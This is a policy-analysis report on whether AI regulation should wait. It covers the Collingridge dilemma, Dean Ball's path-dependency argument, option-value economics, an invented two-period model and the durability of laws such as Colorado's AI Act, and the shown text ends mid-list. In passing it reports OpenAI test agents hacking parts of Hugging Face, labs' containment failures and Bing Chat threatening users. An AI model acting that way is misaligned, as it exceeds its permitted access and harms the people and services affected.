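# Risks of premature AI regulation as an argument for waiting

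## What the argument for waiting says

Most laws made specifically for artificial intelligence date from the 2020s, when companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released general-purpose systems that could write, program and answer questions in nearly any field. Much of the debate about further laws concerns frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) and catastrophic risk (the chance that AI leads to mass deaths or to damage from which a society could not recover). Among people who take catastrophic risk seriously, many want binding rules soon, while others want governments to wait. Those who want to wait object to premature regulation, meaning binding rules that a government adopts before it knows enough about the risks to target them well.

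Advocates of waiting argue that passing a law early is itself hard to undo. In *How Not to Embarrass the Future* (2025), the legal scholars Gregory Dickinson and Kevin Frazier write, "Regulatory mistakes today will harden tomorrow into obstacles to innovation." They say that a new statute changes what companies expect and how they do business, and that the people who work on compliance become a group with an interest in keeping it. If they are right, not knowing how dangerous a technology will become is a reason to want protection, but also a reason to doubt that the protection on offer is the right one. The case for regulating now therefore needs more than uncertainty. It also needs a premise about whether regulating too early or waiting too long would be worse and harder to correct.

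### The Collingridge dilemma

The argument draws on a problem that David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. When a technology is still easy to control, people know too little about its harms to justify controlling it. By the time the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018). The philosopher Marvin Croy retells Collingridge's example of the motor car in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (1996). In 1908 it would have been easy to change the car's design and use, but nobody could foresee the air pollution or the lead in the petrol. Decades later everyone could see the effects, but too much depended on the car to change it easily. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the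 UCLA Law Review, attributes the late loss of control to groups that form around a technology and have an interest in keeping it. Dickinson and Frazier say that such groups form around statutes too.

Collingridge wanted societies to keep several technical options open and to prefer decisions they could correct, rather than rush or simply wait, as Genus and Stirling recount. In the definition Croy quotes, a decision is easy to correct when people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and when the damage is small and they can repair it at little expense. Collingridge had technologies in mind, but the test works just as well on laws. A statute is hard to correct if its failure takes ten years to show and its repeal takes a new majority. The release of a model is also hard to correct if its dangers come to light only after thousands of people have copied it.

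Croy also points out that keeping a decision correctable requires some sacrifice, and that early in a technology's development nobody can say how much is justified. If we could predict nothing, he argues, we would have no reason to prefer one path over another and might as well choose at random. This is a problem for anyone who argues for waiting on the basis of ignorance alone, because waiting makes sense only if we can predict that useful knowledge will arrive before the harm does.

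### Dean Ball and path dependency

People can argue for waiting while believing that AI is dangerous and that regulation is sometimes good, as Dean Ball does. Ball was the main staff writer of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025. In an interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, recorded that September, he put the chance of superintelligence within 20 years at "upwards of 80%, maybe 90%". By superintelligence he meant, roughly, AI that is robustly better than humans in all cognitive domains. He worried about terrorists using AI to start a pandemic, and about AI companies growing so rich that ordinary people lose their power to defend their interests. He still called most existing regulatory proposals premature.

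Ball also does not reject all regulation. By the time of the interview he supported SB 53, a California bill on frontier models, though he had opposed its predecessor, SB 1047, the year before. Earlier in 2025, he and Ramakrishnan had proposed statutes that cover large AI developers as organisations, rather than particular models or uses, in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*.

Ball urges caution because of path dependency, meaning that early choices narrow later ones. He told 80,000 Hours that "you can do small things now" but should not take "big ambitious steps", because a wrong guess could lock society into the outcome it feared. One of his examples is open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone can copy, run and modify them. Ball said that neither he nor legislators know whether such models are a terrible idea or would stop a few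 companies from accumulating too much power. If they would, an early safety law that stifled them would do lasting damage.

His other example is more technical. Models in 2025 were poor at learning new skills after training. Developers might solve this by letting a model take in far more text at once, which Ball thought would change the governance problem little. They might instead build models that keep updating their own parameters as they work. A rule that relies on testing a finished model before release would fit these models badly, because they would keep changing after release. Ball did not want to write law that assumed either outcome.

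He makes an exception where both the threat and the remedy are well defined, as with quantum computers. Researchers have very good reason to expect that these machines could break existing encryption, and they know the answer is to develop new encryption and set standards for it, so he favours acting before the threat arrives. He sees defences against biological and cyber attacks as similar, though less well defined. His argument for waiting therefore applies mainly to rules for AI systems as a whole, where he thinks the problem is still unclear.

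Ball also sets a high standard for evidence. In *How I Approach AI Policy*, a September 2025 essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, he writes that he will let a forecast guide his personal decisions long before he lets it guide a recommendation that could affect millions of people. In the interview he suggested that being 60 or 70% confident in a picture of the future was not enough. This modesty is attractive, but leaving a technology without rules also affects millions of people, and Ball does not hold that choice to the same standard. A reader made much the same point in a comment beneath the essay, asking whether caution also locks in a path of inaction during a critical window. When his interviewer, Rob Wiblin, asked whether restraint gives the best expected result, given the risk of being mistaken, Ball agreed that it does. That claim depends on how likely each kind of error is and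 how much harm it would do, which modesty alone cannot establish.

Ball thinks a model is unlikely to turn against humanity on its own. Wiblin remarked that people's views on this question are often the best predictor of their views on AI governance. Someone who thinks this is much more likely than Ball does could accept everything he says about path dependency and still want strict rules now.

### Other versions of the argument

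In *Law Proofing the Future*, published in January 2026, Dickinson defends what he calls general-purpose law, the existing rules on compensation for harm, contract, property and criminal punishment. Courts adapt these rules to new machines case by case, so on his view fraud law still applies when a chatbot commits the fraud. He argues that legislators cannot gather the knowledge they would need to write good technology-specific rules, that organised industries bend such rules to their advantage, and that agencies then struggle to update them.

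This does not carry over very well to catastrophic risk, because courts mostly act after someone has suffered harm, and compensation requires a defendant who can pay and victims who are alive to sue. Ball himself mocked the idea that liability settles the matter, saying he looked forward to suing a terrorist who causes a pandemic. Dickinson holds that AI's core problems are not so different from those the law has long handled, while Ball expects AI to change the practice of government itself. They give similar advice despite nearly opposite views of the technology, so evidence for one's argument does not automatically support the other's.

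Will Rinehart, a senior fellow at the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, applies an idea from finance to AI regulation in *Is AI Moving Too Fast or Is Regulation?* (The Dispatch, January 2025). He compares a regulator to a firm that holds a real option, which is the right but not the obligation to invest later. A regulator who acts now gives up some option value, the benefit of keeping a choice open until more is known. Rinehart concludes that a fair assessment of a new rule has to count both its immediate net benefits and its effect on future flexibility.

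This is the clearest statement of why delay can be valuable even to someone who expects to regulate eventually. But Rinehart was arguing against bills in Texas and Virginia that dealt largely with discrimination and consumer protection, and he urged legislators to focus on actual harms rather than theoretical ones. That advice is hard to apply to catastrophic risk. The option to regulate later is also worth very little once a law can no longer prevent the harm.

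Elad Gil, who invests in technology start-ups, wrote in *AI Regulation* (2023) that it was "too early" to regulate. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, was about six months old. Gil called himself a "long term AI doomer" and expected AI to become an existential risk over decades, but he wanted to hold off on broader rules until it did. In the meantime he favoured only narrow measures, such as export controls on chip technology and incident reporting. His essay does not explain how a government would recognise that point early enough to act.

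Some of these people have a stake in the outcome. Rules that raise the cost of entering a market directly affect a start-up investor's returns. In June 2026 Ball announced that he was joining OpenAI, where he would lead a new team working on frontier AI policy and the company's internal governance (Axios, *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI*, 2026). Dina (2026), in *OpenAI hires Trump's AI architect and Google's Shazeer*, linked the appointment to the company's preparations for a stock-market listing. Ball had published the main statements of his position before he took the job, and he told The Cognitive Revolution, in *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, that he would keep an independent public voice. Readers can judge his arguments from 2024 and 2025 on their content, but since July 2026 he has been writing as an executive of a company that frontier rules would bind.

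### The alleged harms and the opposing premise

Across these versions, the case against early rules comes down to five alleged harms:

- Early rules may rest on the wrong risk model, that is, a mistaken account of what could go wrong, through whom and by what route.
- They may stay in force after they have failed, because changing them has become costly; this persistence is called lock-in.
- They may protect incumbents, the companies already established in the market, which can afford compliance work that new entrants cannot.
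- They may push AI development into countries with looser rules, where the first government has no say over it.
- They may discredit later safety efforts, if the public comes to associate AI safety with paperwork that protects nobody.

Some of these claims may be true even if others are false. For example, a rule could be easy to repeal but still favour large companies while it lasts.

The premise that releasing AI is also hard to undo counts against all five. A developer who publishes a model's parameters cannot recall the copies. Even if the parameters stay private, a capability can spread from its first developer to many others, a process called diffusion, until no single government can control it. Gil concedes this when he writes that "the genie is out of the bottle", though he offers it as a reason not to regulate. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, add that governments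 need a long time to build the capacity to regulate well, so those that wait for certainty may have too little time to prepare. They share the worry about bad early rules, and propose that governments hold back from heavy regulation while building expertise, reporting channels and legal authority now, largely at the taxpayer's expense.

Much therefore depends on warning shots, AI incidents or test results serious enough to alert governments but not themselves catastrophes. If these come early and are easy to interpret, waiting is less risky. One possible warning shot came in July 2026, when hundreds of OpenAI's test agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, hacked parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). LawAI (2026), a legal research institute,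 noted that Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute disclosed serious containment failures of their own within weeks. Ball, speaking at Harvard in October, expected worse incidents to follow and predicted that much of frontier AI governance "will be built in a state of crisis". His forecast is awkward for supporters of waiting, himself included, because they hope better evidence will produce better rules, and legislators in a crisis may have the evidence but no time to use it well.

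### The laws already in force

By December 2026, some governments have already regulated AI. The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024. The Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines in August 2026. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and The Cognitive Revolution describes its transparency provisions as converging with those of New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. Other state laws address issues unrelated to catastrophic risk. Nevada and Illinois, for example, have barred chatbots from providing mental health services. The United States still has no federal statute for frontier models. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, describes a burst of activity in June, when a White House executive order, a proposal from OpenAI and a bipartisan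 draft bill appeared at almost the same time. Congress can still choose whether to wait, while European and Californian legislators are now deciding whether to keep, amend or repeal laws they have already passed.

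## Weighing a rule that cannot be undone against a harm that cannot be undone

When a step is hard to reverse and waiting would bring useful information, the freedom to decide later has value in itself. Environmental economists call this quasi-option value. Rinehart's case for regulatory restraint in The Dispatch relies on a closely related idea. In environmental economics, where the idea originated, it supported nearly the opposite advice because the developer was the one taking the irreversible step.

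### Quasi-option value

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied projects that permanently destroy part of the natural environment before anyone knows what it is worth. They concluded that an efficient policy will generally restrict such projects to some extent. Henry reached a similar result in *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (1974) while studying a ring road that would cut through public forests around Paris. He showed that planners who replace uncertain values with their averages take irreversible steps too often, even if they are not risk-averse.

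The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a manual on cost-benefit analysis, gives the example of an owner who can keep a forest or permanently clear it for farming. Keeping it for two periods is worth 320 in total if the forest turns out to be valuable, but only 60 if it turns out to be ordinary. Keeping it for one period and then clearing it is worth 140 in either case. An owner who waits to learn the forest's value will therefore keep a valuable forest and clear an ordinary one. If the two outcomes are equally likely, waiting is worth 230 on average, while deciding today to keep the forest for good is worth 190. The difference of 40 is the value of being able to use the information when it comes.

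In the notation of Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, lightly simplified, the option value is

E[max(A, B)] − max(E[A], E[B])

where A and B are the later payoffs from developing and from preserving, and E is the average over everything that might turn out to be true. The left-hand term is the payoff to someone who finds out and then chooses. The right-hand term is the payoff to someone who chooses beforehand, using averages. The difference is never negative, since a decision-maker can always ignore the news. But Fisher points out that it is positive only if the decision-maker both learns something by waiting and is still free to act on it.

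If we apply Arrow and Fisher's reasoning about land to AI, releasing a dangerous capability corresponds to clearing the forest, and the option worth protecting is not to release it. Rinehart's regulator protects the option not to legislate. Both options can be valuable at the same time, so we need a way to weigh them against each other.

### When the policy is irreversible too

In *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, the economist Robert Pindyck (1998) explained that ordinary cost-benefit analysis ignores two irreversible effects of pollution policy. A rule against pollution makes companies buy equipment they cannot resell, so a regulator who acts now gives up the chance to find out first whether the expense is necessary. Ignoring these sunk costs biases the analysis towards regulating. But some pollution lingers for decades, so acting now also prevents lasting damage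 that later action could not, and leaving this out biases the analysis against regulating.

In a later paper, Pindyck (2001), in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, gave a numerical example. A policy costs $2 billion and has expected benefits of $2.5 billion, so the ordinary analysis recommends it at once. In ten years, however, the regulator will learn whether the pollutant does $10 or $30 of damage per ton each year. Taking this into account, waiting is better by $87 million. Pindyck then varied his assumptions one at a time:

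- If the pollutant disappears from the environment at 1% a year instead of 2%, acting now is better by $162 million.
- If the regulator can recover 90% of the policy's cost by reversing it, acting now is better by $98 million.

The regulator in this example would not reverse the policy if it could recover less than 62.5% of the cost, even after learning that the pollutant does little damage, because too much of the money would already be gone. Similarly, a legal power to repeal an AI rule may be of little use if companies have already rebuilt their operations around the rule.

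Pindyck also found that greater uncertainty about damage strengthened the case for waiting, which counts against treating uncertainty as a reason for early action. When he widened the range of possible damage from $10–30 to $0–40 per ton, keeping the average at $20, the advantage of waiting rose from $87 million to $506 million. Waiting helps because the regulator can avoid a wasted policy if the pollutant proves harmless, and the lower the possible damage, the more waste is avoided. The higher damage at the top of the range doesn't affect this calculation, because the regulator adopts the policy in that case anyway.

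This does not apply directly to AI. Pindyck explains that uncertainty favours delay in his models because a policy commits society to a whole future path, whereas a short delay adds only a short period's emissions. But during a short delay in regulating AI, a developer could publish the parameters of a dangerous model. Pindyck also concedes that treating all of a policy's costs as sunk may be extreme.

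### A two-period model for AI

The following model and its numbers were invented for this report to show which facts the argument for waiting depends on.

In the first period, a government either passes a rule or waits, before anyone knows whether AI is dangerous. If it is, the danger may spread irreversibly before anyone learns of it, and the government can then do nothing more. If people see the danger in time, the government tries to deal with it in the second period, when it has to pass its first rule if it waited or correct its existing rule if it acted early.

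| Symbol | Meaning | Starting value | Section that bears on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | Probability that AI is dangerous | 0.1 | Discussed below |
| D | Damage if the danger is not stopped | 1,000 | Discussed below |
| λ | Probability that a danger spreads beyond recall before anyone learns of it | 0.2 | Why released AI capabilities are hard to take back |
| q | Probability that a government which waited acts successfully on a danger seen in time | 0.7 | Whether governments act once the danger is visible |
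| e | Fraction of the harm that an early rule prevents | 0.5 | Rules written for the wrong risk; Whether early rules move AI development abroad |
| r | Probability that the government can later correct or repeal an early rule | 0.5 | How hard AI rules are to amend or repeal; Backlash against badly designed rules and its cost to later safety efforts; Early rules designed to be easy to change |
| k | Initial cost of an early rule | 5 | Whether early rules favour the largest companies |
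| K | Further cost if AI is benign and the rule is stuck | 50 | Whether early rules favour the largest companies; Whether early rules move AI development abroad; Past technologies said to have been regulated too early |

The expected cost of waiting is

pD[λ + (1 − λ)(1 − q)]

Here pD is the expected damage if nobody ever acts. The bracketed term is the share of that damage that still occurs if the government waits, either because the danger spreads before anyone learns of it or because the government sees it in time but fails to stop it. With the starting values, pD is 100 and the bracketed term is 0.44, so the expected damage from waiting is 44.

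The expected cost of acting early is

k + (1 − p)(1 − r)K + pD{λ(1 − e) + [1 − λ(1 − e)](1 − r)(1 − e)}

The first term is the initial cost, 5. The second is the cost of being stuck with an unneeded rule, 22.5. The third is the harm that occurs despite the rule, 32.5. The rule reduces the probability of an unstoppable spread from λ to λ(1 − e). If people then see the danger in time, the government corrects the rule with probability r and prevents the harm. If it cannot correct the rule, the old one stays and prevents only the fraction e of the harm. Acting early therefore costs 60 in total.

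With these numbers, waiting is better, even though the early rule reduces the damage from AI. Raising r to 0.9 lowers the loss from acting early to 24, well below the 44 from waiting. If r is 0.5 again and λ rises to 0.8, the loss is 86 from waiting and 82.5 from acting early. The early rule is then slightly better, although it is no easier to correct than in the first case.

Acting early becomes the better choice if r rises above 0.68, λ rises above 0.69, q falls below 0.5, or the fraction e rises above 0.76. Any one of these changes is enough with the other starting values held fixed. A person who thinks the danger is more likely than about 21% should also prefer the early rule, even if they accept every other number. This fits Wiblin's remark about how well such beliefs predict views on governance.

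The formula favors early rules by assuming that a government that manages to correct its rule always stops the harm, while a government that waited stops it only with probability q. A government that can change its rule could still choose the wrong change, although an existing rule may come with inspectors and reporting channels that make a second attempt easier. If the correction also succeeds only with probability q, the expected loss from the early rule is about 67 with the starting values, 36 with r at 0.9, and 87 with λ at 0.8. An easily corrected rule is still better than waiting, but the early rule loses its narrow advantage in the case of rapid spread, where the expected loss from waiting is 86.

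The model also uses a single r for two different political tasks. If AI proves benign, the government has to loosen or repeal the rule, perhaps against the wishes of people who earn their living from compliance. If AI proves dangerous, it has to strengthen the rule against the wishes of the companies. There is no reason the two tasks should be equally easy. A backlash against a bad early rule could make repeal easy and strengthening nearly impossible.

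### Unknown probabilities and unlimited damage

Critics can fairly object that nobody can measure p. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), by Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, quotes the Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who say that estimating the probability of risk from artificial general intelligence "is not meaningful" because there are no past data to calibrate it. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that policymakers should not commit themselves based on speculative estimates.

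The objection also counts against waiting. A government that declines to regulate because it cannot estimate p is still assuming that p, or the damage, is small enough to justify waiting. Break-even values help a little, because judging whether a danger's probability is above or below 21% is easier than estimating it exactly. But thoughtful people's estimates range from well below 21% to well above it, and the break-even value itself changes whenever another number in the calculation does. The OECD chapter suggests that waiting can still be worthwhile when nobody knows the probabilities, provided that the delay reveals something about them. Several quiet years may reveal little about the probability of a catastrophe that has never happened.

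The damage D is just as troublesome. With the starting values, if AI is dangerous, 44% of the harm still occurs when the government waits and 32.5% when it acts early. The early rule is therefore better once D exceeds about 2,400. If D stands for human extinction and has no upper limit, the costs k and K stop mattering. The argument then justifies any rule that reduces the risk at all, so it is little help in choosing between restrictions.

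Even unlimited damage does not always favour early rules. If the rule fits the danger poorly, with e at 0.2, 49.6% of the harm gets through under the early rule. This is more than under waiting, because half the time the poor rule cannot be undone and blocks a better one. Raising D then strengthens the case for waiting. People who think only catastrophe matters still need to know whether a rule would work and whether they could fix it.

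K may also be too low. If a mistaken law entrenched the power of a few companies, as Ball fears, and that were as bad as the catastrophe the law was meant to prevent, K should be 1,000. The loss from acting early would then be 109.5 even with r at 0.9, while the loss from waiting would still be 44. Much of the disagreement between Ball and advocates of early rules may be about whether over-regulation is a limited harm or a possible catastrophe.

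### How governments learn

So far, the model has treated learning as a matter of luck. Published economic models of AI regulation include more detail about how people learn about the danger, and their conclusions differ depending on how that learning happens in each model.

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) assume that people learn about a new technology's risk as time passes. In their model, each sector of the economy can keep an old technology or adopt a new one that improves faster but may cause a disaster at an unknown date. If the disaster comes, some sectors cannot switch back, and the damage is greater the more capable the technology has become. Each year without a disaster makes people a little more confident that none is coming. The best plan in the model is to adopt slowly, starting with the sectors where a disaster would do least harm, and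 to speed up once a disaster looks unlikely.

The delays can be long. Acemoglu and Lensman work through an example with a 20% initial chance that a disaster is coming, an expected wait of 20 years before it arrives if so, and a 50% chance that a sector cannot switch back. They got the 20% by doubling a median estimate of about 10% for existential risk, taken from a survey of AI experts, to allow for less severe misuse. If the new technology raises growth from 2% to 2.6% a year, full adoption should take about 40 years, and if it raises growth to 3.8%, almost 60. The more productive technology deserves more caution in this example because its potential damage grows with its abilities, while the benefits lost to a short delay matter less when future growth is so high.

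In this model, private companies adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. A separate tax for each sector would correct this. The best tax eventually falls to zero only if people learn about the danger faster than the technology improves. Where such taxes are impractical, the government can bar the most dangerous sectors from using the technology until a set date. Acemoglu and Lensman prove that some policy of this kind always does better than no regulation.

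This is a strong argument against leaving adoption to the market, but it does not answer Ball. The ideal tax adjusts continuously and without difficulty as beliefs change, which means r is 1 in the two-period model. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore leave out the risk that a rule will outlive its purpose. They also grant that the regulator needs some knowledge of which sectors could do the most harm, which amounts to assuming that e is fairly high.

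Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, changes Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption about learning. They assume people can find out about the harm without using the technology, which Gans calls "lab learning". In his own model, people have to use the technology to find out. The more widely they adopt AI in the first period, the more likely they are to discover any harm before the second. If they can reverse adoption, this gives them a reason to adopt faster.

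Suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 in each period, would do damage of 5 if harmful, and society values the next period at 90% of this one. Without learning, adoption is worthwhile only if the probability of harm is below 20%. In Gans's reversible case, full adoption is worthwhile up to about 32%, because society learns after one period whether AI is harmful and can stop if it is. When adoption is irreversible, the result depends on the government's initial beliefs. A government that would otherwise have adopted AI at once should slow down, while one that would have refused may do better to allow a little in order to learn.

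Gans offers the best available economic argument against delay, and it is persuasive for many everyday harms. Researchers cannot easily learn in a laboratory how chatbots will change schooling or how a new social media algorithm will affect its users. But Gans was considering job losses, misinformation and cybersecurity threats, which he describes as similar to the harms of earlier information technologies. His argument is much weaker for catastrophic risk. In his model, damage rises in proportion to adoption, so a small trial does little harm, but an AI system that could help someone start a pandemic might need only one malicious user to cause one.

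*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) recommends a policy centered on limited trials. It considers a developer who is more optimistic about the risks than the rest of society, and a regulator who cannot observe how optimistic the developer is. Taxing the harm does not solve this problem, because a developer who expects little harm also expects to pay little tax, and the regulator does not know how far to raise the rate to compensate. A two-stage rule works better. The regulator first decides whether to allow full release or require a test on a limited group of users, and after a test decides whether to approve or withdraw the system.

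Guerreiro and colleagues cite Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to restrict access to its Claude Mythos model, under the name Project Glasswing, so that it could learn about the model's risks before a wider release. This shows that a leading developer will sometimes hold back a product while it learns, but others might not do so without a rule, and the test group might not include the kind of user who causes a catastrophe. In Guerreiro and colleagues' model too, harm to others rises in proportion to the number of users, as it does across sectors in Acemoglu and Lensman's. All three models therefore describe harms that build up with use better than they describe harms that one person could cause with one copy.

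The two-stage rule also allows for revision, because the regulator decides again once the test results are available. This partly addresses the worry about lock-in for individual systems, but the government might still be unable to drop the testing requirement itself if it proved useless.

Each of these models assumes that someone will report what they learn, which Casper and colleagues doubt. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat, an AI search assistant, sometimes threatened its users, and Microsoft never published a report on what went wrong. Companies also have a legal reason to keep quiet, since a written warning about a product can later be used against them in court. A government that waits for evidence may therefore wait for information that companies have good reason not to produce.

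Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which restrict what developers may do, from process rules, which require developers to document and report what they do. They accept that poor evidence can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner. They list fifteen aims for process rules, including registration of frontier models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. In the two-period model, a successful process rule would lower λ, because people would find dangers sooner, and raise q, because governments would know more when they had to act.

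This is a serious problem for a blanket policy of waiting. If learning depends on disclosure, and disclosure depends on law, then delaying every law also delays the knowledge that was supposed to justify waiting. Reporting rules still involve guesswork, because a government has to decide who must register. It might set a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a model falls under the rule. Casper and colleagues accept that such thresholds can be poor measures of risk, but they consider the harm from a mistake "practically negligible", since some companies would merely do more paperwork than legislators intended. Dickinson and Frazier would consider the harm much greater, because they expect a compliance lobby.

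## How hard AI rules are to amend or repeal

Dickinson and Frazier expect a compliance lobby to defend an AI law long after the law has stopped being useful. Their worry is about r, the chance in the two-period model of correcting or repealing an early rule. Whether waiting is better depends partly on r, and therefore on how often legislators manage to change such laws. American legal scholars have debated a similar question for more than thirty years, and since 2023 there have been several AI rules to test their theories on.

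### Why rules persist

Laws tend to last because they stay in force by default, and changing them requires several bodies to agree. Amending a federal statute in the United States normally requires both chambers of Congress to pass the same text and the president to sign it. In the European Union, the Commission has to propose the change, and then the Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, have to approve it. If three bodies each had an 80% chance of supporting a change and decided independently, all three would agree only about half the time. Real bodies don't decide independently, since one party may control all of them, but a single body's objection can still block a change that most people favour.

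Legislators are also short of time. Colorado's legislature, for example, normally sits for only 120 days a year. A bill to fix an old statute competes with the budget and whatever is in the news, and few voters will notice if nobody fixes it.

Companies that expect a rule to cost them money have a reason to oppose it before it applies. Once they have hired staff and redesigned their products to comply, repeal would recover little of what they spent and would spare new competitors the same expense. Some of these companies may therefore start to defend the rule, as may the lawyers and auditors who sell compliance services. If this is right, a rule should be easiest to change before it takes effect.

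Congress often leaves the details of a law to an agency, but agency rulemaking can also be slow. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, an agency usually publishes a proposed rule, takes public comments and then issues a final rule with a short explanation. Thomas McGarity, a law professor at the University of Texas, argued in *Some Thoughts on "Deossifying" the Rulemaking Process* (1992) that this process had become so burdened with extra procedures, analyses and outside reviews that its advantage over deciding cases one at a time was no longer so clear. Legal scholars call this slowdown ossification.

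*Testimony of Thomas O. McGarity* (2013), given to a Senate subcommittee, explains how ossification protects old rules. Companies hire consultants and lawyers to attack every detail of a proposal, and the agency has to answer every objection because a court might otherwise send the whole rule back. An agency that has been through this once "has every incentive to leave well enough alone." The Environmental Protection Agency has a legal duty to re-examine its national air quality standards every five years, but McGarity said it had rarely completed a review unless a lawsuit forced it to. He added that agencies are less willing to experiment with temporary rules when they expect any change to be costly and probably irreversible.

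Other researchers doubt that ossification is widespread. In *Testing the Ossification Thesis*, Yackee and Yackee (2012) studied the rules that the Department of the Interior proposed and issued through notice and comment between 1950 and 1990. The department took only a little longer on average after 1975, when ossification had supposedly set in, than before, and throughout the study period it finished most rules within a year of proposing them. Their earlier study, *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance* (2010), covered all active federal rule-writing agencies from 1983 to 2006. It found signs that procedural constraints may even speed rules up, although the effect may fade or reverse as a proposal gets older. The Regulatory Review's *In Search of Slowness* (2012) cites a still earlier study of 150 EPA rules, by Neil Kerwin and Scott Furlong, which found barely any link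 between White House review and the time a rule took.

Pierce (2012), in *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*, replied that the theory was only ever about controversial, high-stakes rules, of which there are roughly a hundred a year. He also objected that the Yackees started counting too late, since much of the work comes before an agency publishes its proposal. Wendy Wagner and two colleagues had studied 90 EPA rules and found that the agency spent about four years preparing a proposal and another year and a half completing the rule. At that ratio, a rule that takes two years from proposal to completion takes more than seven in total. In his testimony, McGarity accepted the narrower version of the theory, conceding that the process works reasonably well for minor rules and even for many with a large economic impact.

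A federal licensing scheme for frontier models would be a high-stakes rule by any definition, so the narrower claim, about high-stakes rules, is the relevant one here. The evidence for it is thinner than its supporters' confidence suggests. Pierce himself admitted that most studies of high-stakes rules had looked at only one or a few cases, and that nobody had measured a large sample. But the Yackees' figures do not show that old rules are easy to change either, because they measure how quickly agencies issue rules, and an agency could issue new rules quickly while ignoring its old ones.

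### The Electronic Communications Privacy Act

Critics of outdated technology law often cite the Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986. Email providers then rarely kept messages for more than a few months, as The Century Foundation explains, and the law treated anything older than 180 days as abandoned property that investigators could obtain from a provider without a warrant. People now keep years of email, and the rule exposes nearly all of it.

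In April 2016 the House of Representatives voted 419 to 0 to replace the 180-day rule with a warrant requirement for emails of any age, as Fortune (2016) reported. The bill then stalled in the Senate because a handful of Republicans opposed it. The House passed it again in February 2017, and Fortune (2017) noted that Microsoft and other technology companies had lobbied for the change for years. Captain Compliance's *Email Privacy Act Introduced in U.S. House to Require Warrants* still treats the 180-day rule as current law and describes another attempt to pass the bill, with sponsors from both parties in the Senate.

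This is good evidence that a few opponents in one chamber can preserve a rule that almost everyone else wants to change. It is weaker evidence that a compliance lobby keeps bad rules alive, because here the regulated companies wanted the change. Investigators stood to lose from it, because the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission could get old emails with a subpoena, which involves less judicial oversight than a warrant. Congress has amended other parts of the Act, including through the 2018 CLOUD Act, which confirmed that American authorities can demand data that US providers store abroad. MIT Technology Review's *Why Congress Can't Seem to Fix This 30-Year-Old Law* had predicted that the first Trump administration would prefer updates that strengthened the FBI's powers to ones that weakened them.

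The 180-day rule is also an example of a protection that became too weak and that legislators could not strengthen. Advocates of waiting usually worry about the opposite problem, a restriction that turns out to be too strict. Dickinson gives the example of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which Congress wrote in the same year, 1986, to punish people who broke into government computers. In 1996 Congress extended the law to almost any computer with an internet connection, and some courts then read it so broadly that an employee who checked personal email at work might have broken federal law. The Supreme Court rejected that reading in 2021, in a case about a police officer who had searched a licence-plate database for personal reasons.

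Courts can therefore correct a law when the legislature does not, although here it took them 25 years. They also had a vague phrase to interpret, "exceeds authorized access." A judge has much less room to reinterpret a rule that sets a number, such as 180 days.

### Biden's executive order

President Biden signed an executive order on AI in October 2023 that, among other things, required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety test results to the federal government. Donald Trump could revoke it without a vote in Congress, and did so on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term and less than fifteen months after Biden signed it.

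Some of what was set up around the order outlasted it. The Commerce Department kept its AI Safety Institute, which tests models, and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. But the reporting duty had ended, and companies that still shared test results did so voluntarily or under other arrangements.

An executive order is close to ideal for anyone worried mainly about lock-in, but a president can revoke a useful order as quickly as a useless one. Companies also have less reason to make lasting changes for a rule that may end after the next election.

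### Colorado's AI Act

Statutes should be harder to undo, and Colorado offers a good test. In May 2024 the state adopted SB 24-205, which LawFuel's *Colorado's AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado's AI Act* (2026) calls the country's first comprehensive state AI law. It covered AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a home, a loan, medical care or insurance. Businesses that used these systems would have had to run risk management programmes, assess the systems' impact every year and take reasonable care to prevent discrimination.

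Industry disliked Colorado's AI law, SB 24-205, from the start, and Governor Jared Polis also had reservations. Legislators tried to rewrite it in 2025 but could not agree, even in a special session that August, and only moved its starting date from 1 February to 30 June 2026. In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to stop the law, and the federal Department of Justice intervened. On 14 May, before the law had applied to anyone, the state repealed it and replaced it with SB 26-189, which takes effect on 1 January 2027.

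On the face of it, this refutes the claim that early AI laws are nearly impossible to remove. Colorado got rid of a landmark statute within two years. But it did not go back to having no law. PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026), which summarises an analysis by the law firm Mintz, describes a new statute that is broader than the old one in some respects and narrower in others:

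- It covers "automated decision-making technology", a wider category than the old law's high-risk AI systems.
- It applies when a system's output "materially influences" a decision, even if a person makes the final choice. The old law asked whether the system was a "substantial factor".
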